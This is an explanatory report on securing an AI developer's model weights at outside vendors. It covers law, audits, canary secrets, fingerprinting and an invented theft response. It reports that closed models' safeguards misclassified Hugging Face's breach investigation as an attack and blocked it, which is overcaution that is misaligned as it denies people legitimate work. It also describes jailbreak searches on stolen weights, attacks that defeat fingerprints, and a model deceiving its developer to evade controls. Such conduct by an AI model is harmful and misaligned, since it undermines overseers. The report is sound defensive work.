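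No American court appears to have decided whether copyright protects a model's parameters. A developer could argue that they express its engineers' choices of training data, architecture and dozens of settings, as a photograph expresses the photographer's choices. The comparison is weak because a photographer has a fair idea of the picture before taking it, while nobody can foresee a single value among a trillion parameters. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, by the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, concludes that model weights are largely not copyrightable. It adds that federal copyright law may override some contract terms that merely forbid copying, which is a reason to write Larkfield's contracts around confidentiality and specific security duties. The human-written code that runs the model is easier to protect, so Larkfield should register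 its copyright in that code and ask websites to remove it if it leaks with the parameters.

Two European judgments from November 2025 addressed whether a model contains copies of other people's works, not whether its developer owns a copyright in the parameters. A Munich court found that song lyrics memorised in OpenAI's models were reproductions, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

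### Duties that stay with the developer

A vendor's promise doesn't relieve Larkfield of its own legal duties. The main duties depend on how much computation was used to train the model, measured in basic arithmetic operations.

| Law | Developers covered | Duty concerning parameters | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
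| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation |

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. If Larkfield trained its trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, and used every parameter for each token, training took 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above both thresholds. Larkfield sells a million tokens per second at $10 per million, for revenue of about $315 million a year. That revenue would put it outside California's framework requirement, but the EU's duty would apply if it offered the model in the EU.

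The American laws are also weaker than they look. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its security practices and follow them, but sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer that promises less can comply more easily. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, half of the host's liability cap. A stricter federal regulation, issued in January 2025, would have controlled exports of the parameters of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May that it would rescind the regulation.

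The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories to that chapter commit to defining which attackers their security should withstand, including insiders, and to keeping a register of all devices and locations where parameters are stored. The chapter also covers encryption, access control and outside security reviews. A signatory can't complete the register without knowing where its vendors keep their copies, so its contracts need something like the clauses on locations and logging. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters are already public.

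Developers have made their own rules for models on other companies' machines. The version of Anthropic's scaling policy in force in 2025 required the company to document how a model would meet its ASL-3 security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This is better than accepting the partner's own standard. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so outsiders can't assume that the requirement still applies.

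### Anthropic's share prospectus

A company that sells shares to the public must also warn investors about material risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, offers a rare view of how a leading developer describes its dependence on vendors. According to CBS News, the company warned that states, other outsiders or its own staff could gain unauthorised access to information about its models and other intellectual property, and that someone might pressure employees to share it. None of the press accounts of the filing mentions a theft of Claude's parameters.

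The training halt that Anthropic disclosed in the filing, to protect its weights better, was a postponed start. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had moved the start from November to January, partly to improve the model's alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic's own documents show the original date or the delay, but still accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That reasoning sensibly supports the delay, but gives little evidence of how good the new protection is.

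For a contract drafter, the most important disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing concern its computing suppliers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, and that it warned that major cloud providers compete with it through their own models. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes the terms under which Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI, which develops the rival Grok models. The reported warning concerns prices, placement and access to capacity, but a competitor that hosts a model also guards its parameters, because they have to be on the competitor's machines for the model to run there.

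Most of Anthropic's cloud agreements are noncancelable, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted on the blog thezvi. They include $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon, which Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage". By 30 September its total commitments, nearly all for computing, had reached about $895.4 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The reported terms don't show whether a serious security failure at a host would release Anthropic from these agreements. A developer that has promised to pay for ten years can't credibly threaten to leave in year three, so before signing it has to obtain the right to withdraw its model and stop paying.

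## Checking that outside parties meet the requirements

A vendor can agree to every requirement in a contract and still leave the model on a server that anyone can access. Larkfield, the invented developer, therefore needs evidence of what its vendors do. This evidence ranges from material the vendor supplies itself, which is the weakest, to measurements the vendor doesn't control, which are the strongest.

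| Check, weakest first | What it examines | Period | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What the vendor says it does | The day somebody fills it in | Anything the person answering doesn't know or won't admit |
| Certificate | Whether the vendor manages security in an orderly way | Usually three years, with yearly check-ups | Everything outside the scope the vendor chose |
| Auditor's report | Whether listed controls worked, mostly on samples | Often 6 to 12 months, already past | Systems outside the scope, and cases outside the samples |
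| Customer's own audit | Machines, records and staff that the customer picks | A few days | What changes after the visit |
| Penetration test | What hired attackers can reach | A few weeks | Routes outside the agreed targets, and slower attackers |
| Continuous technical evidence | Every recorded read, key request and connection | All the time | Machines that send no records |
| Canaries | Whether anyone uses a planted secret | Until somebody removes them | Thieves who copy the secret and never use it |

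The ranking is rough, since a good auditor's report is better evidence than a hurried visit by the customer. If somebody uses a canary (a secret that exists in only one place), that place has almost certainly leaked, but an unused canary is only weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

Questionnaires are most useful for requesting records that are tedious to invent, such as the last three export approvals, with names and dates. An honest vendor can send these in ten minutes, while nearly every vendor will say yes if asked only whether it requires two people to approve exports. Larkfield can also check some answers without the vendor's help by searching its public code for credentials, as Wiz did with 50 AI companies. According to ITPro, when Wiz reported its findings, half of its messages got no response or never arrived. Larkfield could test for this by sending a harmless question to each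 vendor's security address and timing the reply.

### ISO 27001 and SOC 2

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company that follows it has to assess its risks, choose controls, make people responsible for them and review the results. The company decides the scope, which can be the whole firm or a single office. For each of the 93 controls listed in the standard, a document called the statement of applicability records whether the company uses it and, if not, why. A certification body checks the company's documents, then checks whether the company does what they describe. It then issues a certificate for three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. The certificate is decent evidence that somebody is in charge of security within the scope, but it doesn't show that any particular machine is secure.

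SOC 2 is an American scheme that produces an accountant's report, although vendors often call it a certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria. The vendor's management describes the system to be examined and chooses which of five categories to include. Security is compulsory, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. An independent accounting firm, which the vendor pays, then gives its opinion. A Type 1 opinion covers whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 opinion also covers whether they worked over a period, and the report lists the tests and any exceptions. Larkfield should ask for a Type 2 report and read the exceptions, because an auditor can give a favourable opinion despite several of them.

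Both schemes let the vendor choose which systems the audit covers, so a vendor can hold a valid certificate or report that doesn't cover the systems holding the model. The certificate may cover the head office when the model runs on rented servers elsewhere. If the vendor bought the servers after the audit period ended, it will usually offer a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed, which is no better evidence than a questionnaire. A SOC 2 report can also leave out the controls of the vendor's own suppliers, which is called the carve-out method. If the vendor's cloud host is carved out, the auditor hasn't tested the building, the hardware or the host's staff. Many reports also list controls that the customer must operate, such as telling the vendor when an employee leaves. If Larkfield overlooks these, the vendor's controls may not work as the auditor described.

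Samples are another weakness. Suppose an auditor examines 25 of the past year's changes to access rights, and 3% of all the changes were improper. The chance that the sample contains none of them is

$$0.97^{25} \approx 47\%$$

With a sample of 60 it would still be 16%. Auditors do more than check samples, but an outside party could be quite careless and still get a clean result on 25 cases.

LiteLLM, the software library through which intruders reached Mercor, advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 on its website when it was compromised in March 2026. TechCrunch reported that LiteLLM had obtained them with the help of Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. Critics had accused Delve of fabricating evidence for its customers and using auditors who approved reports without proper checks, which Delve denied. LiteLLM soon said it would repeat the process with another company and an auditor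 that it chose itself.

Nobody appears to have shown that LiteLLM's compliance documents were unfounded, and sound ones might not have stopped the attack. LiteLLM traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in its build system and that attackers had already tampered with. LiteLLM could truthfully have told an auditor that it scanned its software.

### Audits and penetration tests

The audit clause in Larkfield's contract lets Larkfield's staff choose what to inspect. They should start from a list of machines that the vendor did not write for them. The vendor's data centre bill is a good choice because the data centre charges for every machine, including those the engineers have forgotten. Larkfield can then pick a few machines and ask who can read the files on each.

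In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system. One at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how much the result depends on the choice of targets. Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, took part in Anthropic's program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. According to Anthropic, Cathedral attacked Anthropic's own software for several days before turning to business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, which relays the Washington Post's account of a draft of Cathedral's report, says that AI agents found the routes into internal systems. Cathedral had used flaws in the sales and administration products themselves, and it notified their makers.

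Cathedral and Anthropic disagree about what Cathedral accessed. Big Bang News' *Hackeo a Anthropic* (2026) reports that Cathedral's draft lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, some of them about advanced models. According to the same article, Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems but did not confirm access to the kinds of information on Cathedral's list. That article and TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* both report Anthropic's statement that Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights.

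Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic had just filed to sell shares. Cathedral sells security services to the American government, and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) remarks that a frightening report is its best advertising. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings for the Post. He called them serious and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside software much better.

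Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to Inc. Russia, it also switched off the affected products and restored them only after their makers confirmed the repairs. That was a sensible response, though Infobae points out that there was enough time before the cut-off to read salaries and transcripts.

The makers of sales software presumably never held any of Anthropic's parameters. A review of only the vendors that hold the parameter file would have missed them, as would a penetration test of only the developer's own code. Larkfield should check what every product connects to as well as what it stores. The three researchers who entered OpenAI's systems in July had also used another company's product. They reported the first flaw they found to both OpenAI and the maker of its forum software, Discourse,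 according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. The work took less than 72 hours and, Infobae reports, less than $3,000 of AI use. At that price, Larkfield could test often, but it needs each vendor's written consent and an agreed list of targets, or it may end up in a dispute like the one Anthropic had with Cathedral.

### Evidence that arrives continuously

A penetration test becomes outdated when the vendor next updates its software, whereas continuous evidence stays current. Larkfield's contract already requires the vendor to report each read of the model. If Larkfield also holds the decryption key, its key service provides a second record, and regular remote attestation shows whether the approved program is still the one running.

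An intruder who controls a server can send false records, but those records have to match the key requests and the network traffic, which is harder to arrange. A forgotten server is a bigger problem because it sends no records, and its absence doesn't raise an alarm unless Larkfield compares the reporting machines with a complete list.

Canaries work without such a list. Larkfield could leave a password for an empty cloud account in the folder beside the model. No legitimate program needs the password, and any attempt to use it would show up in Larkfield's own account, wherever the thief was. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, has tried this on a large scale with the text that customers send to AI services.

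### Moore's two million marked requests

Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million requests to AI services and put a unique fake secret in each. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists access keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts, passwords, web addresses and references to private code repositories. Each secret went to only one provider, and Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, the requests went through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a single key to hundreds of models and passes each request on to a hosting company.

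The most serious finding was evidence of break-ins at at least three hosting companies. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays Ars Technica, reports that attackers used hundreds of the planted AWS keys, some within hours. They searched for stored files and passwords, tried to switch on AI models in the accounts, and added their own users so they could return. They made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model processed them, so Moore inferred that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the host's infrastructure. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* adds that attackers took around 200 keys in the second half of October, and that none of the three hosts knew of the breach until Dragos told them.

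Resellers leaked requests without any break-in. Moore sent identical requests containing secrets to the same model through different resellers, then compared which secrets somebody later used. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers could read and keep customers' requests with ordinary logging functions.

Moore also tested "zero data retention", a setting under which a provider promises not to store requests. A Chinese AI laboratory's systems visited the web addresses planted in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October, including about two-thirds of those marked for no retention or no data collection. The laboratory's systems also visited addresses planted in requests sent to American hosts that resold its models. Moore concluded that a privacy setting binds only the first company that receives a request.

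The two-thirds figure alone is fairly weak evidence of storage, because software can open a link while preparing its answer without storing the request. Late visits are much stronger evidence, because somebody must have kept the address. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* reports that somebody opened planted links days after the team had sent them with the no-retention setting. It also describes a link that was first opened from China, 24 days after it was sent, and then opened by several more devices.

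### Who leaked, and who used the secret

A canary identifies the request that leaked, but several companies may have handled it. Moore's team mapped about 2,000 routes, partly by studying error messages that one company had passed on from another. Hundreds of the routes included a system that the team couldn't identify. Comparing resellers narrows the search to a route but doesn't always show which company on it was at fault.

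The person who uses a stolen key may have bought or found it rather than stolen it. ai.rud.is (2026) describes planted AWS credentials in a separate trap. On 29 August, the machine that had stolen credentials tried them ten seconds after they were issued. On 3 September, a different group working from other addresses made 34 attempts in one second. Anyone who used the second set of addresses to identify the thief would have accused the wrong group.

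The results also don't give a leak rate for the industry, because not every request carried a key, some thieves never use the keys they steal, and the known thefts were concentrated in a few companies and weeks. Dividing 200 stolen keys by two million requests gives a rate of 1 in 10,000, at which a customer who planted 100 canaries would have about a 1% chance of seeing one used. A customer of an affected host in late October would have had a much better chance.

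OpenRouter said nobody had breached its systems. It removed three hosts, told customers who might be affected and adopted Moore's method for its own checks. It also withdrew the no-retention label from 125 endpoints (addresses at which a host offers a model), some as a precaution, until they pass a test. Accounts differ on whether OpenRouter identified the three hosts. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. ENTER.CO names them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, as does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, which relays the security site BleepingComputer.

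These companies gave three different explanations, according to ENTER.CO.

- Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and that an outsider had used it to download stored samples of requests from June and July.
- Phala said that an attacker had compromised a server handling requests for a DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November, and had taken credentials from it.
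- Novita said that a routing error had sent some requests to the developer MiniMax's own service from 28 May to 11 November.

A fourth company, Atlas Cloud, voluntarily withdrew its models for security tests after an incident at a third party. Novita describes a misdirection rather than a break-in, so the three hosts that OpenRouter removed may not be the three where Moore found signs of compromise.

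### What carries over to parameters

Moore tested what happens to requests, and his results don't show that anyone took a model's weights. Requests pass through several companies by design, while a parameter file normally stays with one host, so a reseller can log every question without having a copy of the model. A host that protects its customers' text badly could still protect its weights well. Many of the models involved came from developers that usually publish their parameters, so an intruder had little reason to steal them.

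The break-ins are still relevant to Larkfield. Phala's attacker compromised a server that was processing requests for a model, and an intruder with the right permissions on such a server could read a closed model from its memory. The hosts also failed to notice tens of thousands of uses of stolen keys. That happened on Amazon's systems and not their own, but Larkfield still shouldn't assume that they would notice someone copying a file.

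The method only partly applies to model parameters, because running stolen parameters doesn't set off an alert the way using a planted password does. A thief who takes only the parameter file, and not the passwords that Larkfield leaves beside it, won't trigger one.

### A review of one vendor

Osterby is an invented company with 60 employees that processes insurance claims. It is the second of Larkfield's two vendors that hold a parameter file, and its file is for a version of the model fine-tuned on claims. The file takes up 1 terabyte at 8 bits per parameter and needs SL3 protection. Osterby runs the model on rented servers in a data centre. Larkfield reviews Osterby in November and asks for seven kinds of evidence.

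| Evidence requested | What Osterby supplied | What Larkfield concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 40 answers, including that the model exists only on six production servers | To be checked |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Valid until 2028, for "claims software development, head office" | Does not cover the rented servers |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | January to June, no exceptions | Ended before the model arrived in August |
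| Penetration test report | A test of the customer website in March | Did not include the model's servers |
| Data-centre invoices since August | Charges for seven servers | One more than the questionnaire lists |
| Access records | Complete for six servers | Nothing from the seventh |
| Test of outgoing connections from each server | Blocked on six | Open on the seventh |

The first gap is that no outsider has ever examined the servers that hold the model. All three documents are genuine, but none covers those servers. Larkfield's engineers therefore inspect the six production servers themselves and find the permissions, encryption and network block in order.

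The second gap is worse because it involves a copy of the model that withholding the key won't disable. In September, an engineer at Osterby set up the seventh server to test an update. The serving program had written an unencrypted working copy of the model to a local disk, and he copied that to the new server. He finished the test in two days and forgot about the server, and the colleague who filled in the questionnaire had never heard of it.

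Larkfield next has to judge whether someone has taken the file. The invoices show that the seventh server sent 140 gigabytes out of the data centre between September and November. A full copy at 4 bits would be 500 gigabytes. To fit the model into 140, a thief would have had to cut it to

$$\frac{140 \times 10^{9} \times 8}{10^{12}} \approx 1.1 \text{ bits per parameter}$$

which would probably ruin it. A complete, useful copy is therefore unlikely to have left over the internet. The invoices don't count traffic between machines in the same building, so Larkfield also asks the data centre for its internal traffic records and its visitor log. Neither contains anything unusual.

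Larkfield accepts the first gap until the next audit, relying on its own inspection. Osterby agrees in writing that its next SOC 2 report will cover the model's servers and include the confidentiality category. Larkfield restricts access because of the second gap. Osterby must erase the seventh server's disk within 24 hours while a Larkfield engineer watches, and change the serving program so that it no longer writes working copies. Until Larkfield has tested the change, it will not send Osterby a newer version of the model, and Osterby may not move the current one to another machine.

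Larkfield would have withdrawn the model at once if it had found more than 500 gigabytes of unexplained outgoing traffic, or proof that Osterby's managers knew of the extra copy and concealed it. It will also withdraw the model if the repairs take longer than the 14 days the contract allows. Osterby finishes them on the ninth day. Larkfield repeats the connection test on all the servers, places a canary password on each, lifts the restriction and asks Osterby to send the data centre's invoice every month.

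## Detecting a leak and responding to it

Larkfield had to judge from a data-centre bill whether anyone had taken Osterby's model. Evidence of a leak is often this indirect.

### Signs of a leak

Unusual reads and transfers are the signs Larkfield is most likely to notice before a thief has the whole file. A program might load the model twice in one night, or a machine might send 300 gigabytes to a new address. A new backup routine can look the same as a theft. Traffic records show how much data moved, when it moved and where it went, but not what it contained if the sender encrypted it.

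Use of a canary password is more specific evidence of theft, but it doesn't show that the thief also took the model. The password is a few bytes and the model is a terabyte, so the thief may have only the password.

A file offered for sale online may be a fake. File names and screenshots prove only that the seller has seen a folder. Larkfield can ask, preferably through the police, for small blocks of parameters from ten positions that it picks at random. A seller with only half of the file would have all ten blocks about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰).

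A rival model that behaves like Larkfield's is the weakest of these signs, because distillation produces the same resemblance.

### Comparing a found file with the original

If Larkfield obtains a suspicious file, it should compare hashes first. A match proves that the file is an exact copy, but a mismatch doesn't rule out theft, because the thief may have compressed or divided the file. Larkfield should also keep a hash of each block of parameters, because someone who fine-tunes only a few layers may leave the other blocks unchanged.

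The next step is to compare the parameters themselves. A common measure is the cosine similarity of two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The cosine similarity of two parameter lists is 1 if one is a positive multiple of the other and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The toy loan model had the parameters (−1, 2, 0.5). A lightly fine-tuned copy with (−1, 2.1, 0.4) scores 0.999 against it, and an unrelated model with (1, −0.5, 2) scores −0.19. An unrelated model could score high by chance when there are only three parameters, but with half a million its score would rarely be more than a few thousandths from zero.

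*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a free tool that combines this measure with three others. The tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes from a typical 7-billion-parameter model, always at the same positions, so that samples from different models line up. It picked the right parent for all 13 derived models in the scored test and made no false match in 107 comparisons of unrelated models.

The test was small. The tool made no false matches in 107 trials and identified all 13 derived models, but at 95% confidence its true rate of false matches could be as high as 2.8%, and it could miss up to 21% of derived models. The score also leaves out two difficult cases. One was a compressed copy in a format that the tool can't fully read. The other was a model whose makers had enlarged it from 32 to 48 layers, and the tool found no match for it.

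A false-match rate of 2.8% would be tolerable for checking one suspicious file. In a search of all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face, it would produce about 81,000 false matches.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro model and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the number for days before they saw it compared with the scores of unrelated pairs, which run from roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Larkfield can prepare by comparing its model with a dozen unrelated ones before any dispute begins.

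Heavy fine-tuning makes direct comparison harder. *SELF* (2025) tested six fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2, and two older similarity measures missed some of them. Its own method, which compares singular values and eigenvalues, recognised all six. These values summarise a whole block of parameters and don't depend on the order in which the file lists them. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found the same weakness in the older measures. Statistical tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) found every related pair among 210 pairs of openly published models, and still worked after long fine-tuning. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods designed for text models are poor at identifying models that also handle images.

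A developer can also plant a watermark in the parameters before it hands out a copy. *FPEdit* (2025) changes a few parameters so that the model gives a chosen answer to a chosen question. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) instead gives the model a slight statistical preference in its wording across a whole subject or language. A developer that wants to mark each recipient's copy differently, as Mistral may have done, needs only a few watermarks. Eight watermarks, each present or absent, distinguish 256 copies, enough for Larkfield's 157.

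Thieves rarely leave a model as they found it, so the tests after alteration matter most.

| Change to the model | Comparing parameters | Embedded watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | *SELF* recognised six versions out of six, while older measures missed some | The mark spread across a subject survived fully on three models, while two earlier methods kept 0% to 40% |
| Compression | In Bin Adil and Aamir's test, a copy at about 5 bits per parameter scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model | *FPEdit*'s mark survived almost perfectly |
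| Merging with another model | Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the shares of three merged models to within 0.011 | *FPEdit*'s mark survived 99% to 100% of the time in light merges and 58% in a 7:3 merge |

*FPEdit* reports no false alarms on unmarked models. At 4 bits and below, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't tell a compressed copy of the original from a lightly fine-tuned one, though it still finds the right parent model. This limits direct comparison when a developer has many versions of one model.

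All these results come from people who weren't trying hard to hide a theft. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes as a determined thief might. They defeated all ten while keeping the models useful, so a fingerprint match is much stronger evidence than the lack of one.

### Why similar answers don't prove theft

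Often Larkfield can only query a rival's model and can't compare parameter files. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that fingerprints taken from answers are less reliable than those taken from parameters, because each layer of calculation loses some information about the parameters and the answers vary from one attempt to the next. The paper's method changes a few words in a question without changing its meaning and measures how the answer shifts. This reveals more about the parameters than the answers alone, and the method did better than earlier query-only methods.

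Even with better measurement, it is hard to tell a stolen copy from a distilled student, because the test detects resemblance to the original model and distillation aims to produce that resemblance. Suppose a test flags 95% of stolen copies and 90% of distilled students, and that 1 in 10 suspicious rivals runs a stolen copy while the other nine run distilled students. A positive result then raises the probability of theft only from 10% to 10.5%.

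Published success rates can hide the difference between detecting copied weights and detecting distillation. Shao and colleagues' benchmark of 149 models counts distilled models as derived ones, so flagging them counts as a success. That suits an owner who objects to both kinds of copying, but not one who needs to know whether its weights file has leaked.

Comparing parameters can help show whether a rival copied the model's file or trained its own model on the original's answers. A strong match points to copying, unless both models started from the same published one. A rival will not usually hand over its parameters, but a court can appoint an expert to compare the two files in confidence. The developer can also train its model to give an odd answer to a secret question. If the rival's model gives the same answer, the file was probably copied, because someone who only collected answers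 is unlikely to have asked that question. A watermark spread through ordinary answers is less useful here, since a model trained on those answers may pick it up.

### A theft, hour by hour

At 2:00 on a Saturday morning, somebody tries a canary password from an unfamiliar address. Larkfield has stored that password in only one place, the folder beside the main model at the small company that hosts the model for one region.

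By 2:20, the host has blocked all outgoing traffic from the machine with the folder, at Larkfield's request. Larkfield moves customers to other servers. Watching the intruder for a few more hours might reveal who it is, but a one-gigabit-per-second connection can send 75 gigabytes in ten minutes. The host leaves the machine switched on because its memory may hold evidence that a restart would erase.

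By 4:00, the investigators have stopped every routine that deletes old records and copied the host's logs, the cloud provider's traffic records and the key service's records to a separate system. They record a hash of each file so they can show later that nobody altered it. They also copy the machine's memory. That copy contains the model's parameters, so it becomes the 158th entry in the inventory and needs the same protection as the others.

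Larkfield also needs a tool that will analyze malicious code. CBS News reported that when Hugging Face investigated its July breach, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. Larkfield installed an open-weight model in advance.

By 8:00, it has replaced the credentials, working from machines that the intruder never reached. It starts with those that can create other credentials, since an intruder who still has one could use it to make new ones. It also ends every open session, because changing a password doesn't always log out someone who is already in. Replacing the decryption keys protects the remaining encrypted copies, but not any copy the intruder has already read.

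By 18:00, Larkfield knows which copy of the model was stolen. On Thursday, an intruder using an administrator's stolen password loaded the whole 1-terabyte model to make a 4-bit copy. The read records show the load, but it had looked like a restart because the serving program reads the entire file each time it starts. Traffic records show 500 gigabytes leaving at the host's limit of 64 megabits per second. The transfer took 17.4 hours and ended at midday on Friday, fourteen hours before the canary went off.

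By 2:00 on Sunday, Larkfield has notified the police, its insurer, its other hosts and the customers in that region. It tells them that a complete copy of the main model has leaked, that investigators are still checking whether customer data did too, and when to expect the next update. Larkfield sends this notice before the investigation is finished because the police may still be able to seize the server that received the file.

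On Sunday afternoon, a file appears on a public website. Its hashes don't match because the thief compressed the model, but the parameters score 0.998 and the watermark carries the host's number. Larkfield asks the site to remove the file and sends the file's hash to other large sites so they can block identical uploads. Copyright in parameters is doubtful, and under American law a company that knowingly misstates its rights in a formal copyright notice can owe damages, so Larkfield relies on the site's own rules against stolen data and claims copyright only in the serving code that the thief included.

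During the following week, it reviews every safeguard that assumed the parameters were secret.

- Refusals, filters and account bans no longer restrain anyone who has the file. Larkfield has to judge the model's dangers as if it had no safeguards.
- The holder can search offline for questions that defeat the model's safety training, then use them on Larkfield's live service, which runs nearly the same parameters. Monitoring for repeated attempts will not see the search.
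- Larkfield's small adapter files now need SL3 protection, because the thief has the main model to use them with.
- Limits on log-probabilities no longer protect the last layer of this model. They still matter for its successor.
- Any personal or confidential text that the model memorised in training is open to unlimited questioning.

Public statements need the same review. California's law forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, and New York's will do the same. After a leak, a safety page that still presents restricted access to the model as a safeguard could become such a statement.

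### Exposure with and without downloads

The outcome is very different if Larkfield finds a weakness before anyone uses it. Suppose an engineer discovers that a storage folder containing the model has been open to the internet for nine days. The engineer can close it in a minute, and Larkfield can then check the access logs to see whether anyone downloaded the file.

| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
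|---|---|---|
| Storage access log | Each request, the address it came from and the bytes sent | Everything before somebody switched the log on |
| Delivery network's log | Files that the network sent from its own temporary copies | Requests older than the provider's retention period |
| Network traffic records | Total data sent to each address | Which file it was |
| Key service log | Each request to decrypt the model | Reads of an unencrypted copy |

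A request in the log isn't necessarily a download. The server may have refused it, or the visitor may have asked only for the file's name and size. Partial reads are also common, and a tool like Bin Adil and Aamir's would read a few hundred megabytes. Larkfield has to add up the parts each address received, and then the parts all the addresses received together, because one person can use several addresses.

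If complete logs show no successful reads, the parameters are still secret, and Larkfield has had a near miss. If they show that a stranger received the whole file, Larkfield has to respond as it did on that Saturday. If logs are missing, Larkfield can't rule out a download and should plan for one.

Anthropic's website leak exposed draft blog posts rather than parameters, but it shows why closing access late isn't enough. By 27 March, copies of two drafts had apparently surfaced online, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026).

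### Reporting duties

Few people outside the company may ever hear of a theft like Larkfield's, because the American laws on frontier models don't require the company to report it.

| Rules | Must a developer report a leak that has injured nobody? | Deadline for reportable incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, for developers that signed its safety chapter | Yes, if it is a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days for such a breach |
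| California's SB 53 | No | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | 72 hours |

California counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law. New York's amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same words. New York's 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York.

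Both states also require developers to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, this doesn't cover a theft that hasn't hurt anyone, because it isn't yet a critical safety incident. The one exception is when the model itself deceived its developer to get round the controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

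New York's law was originally broader. The earlier text on the State Senate's website covered theft and "inadvertent release" of weights if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft from Larkfield might well have qualified. The reporting duties in both states apply to every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of revenue, so Larkfield would have to report if somebody used the stolen model to injure people.

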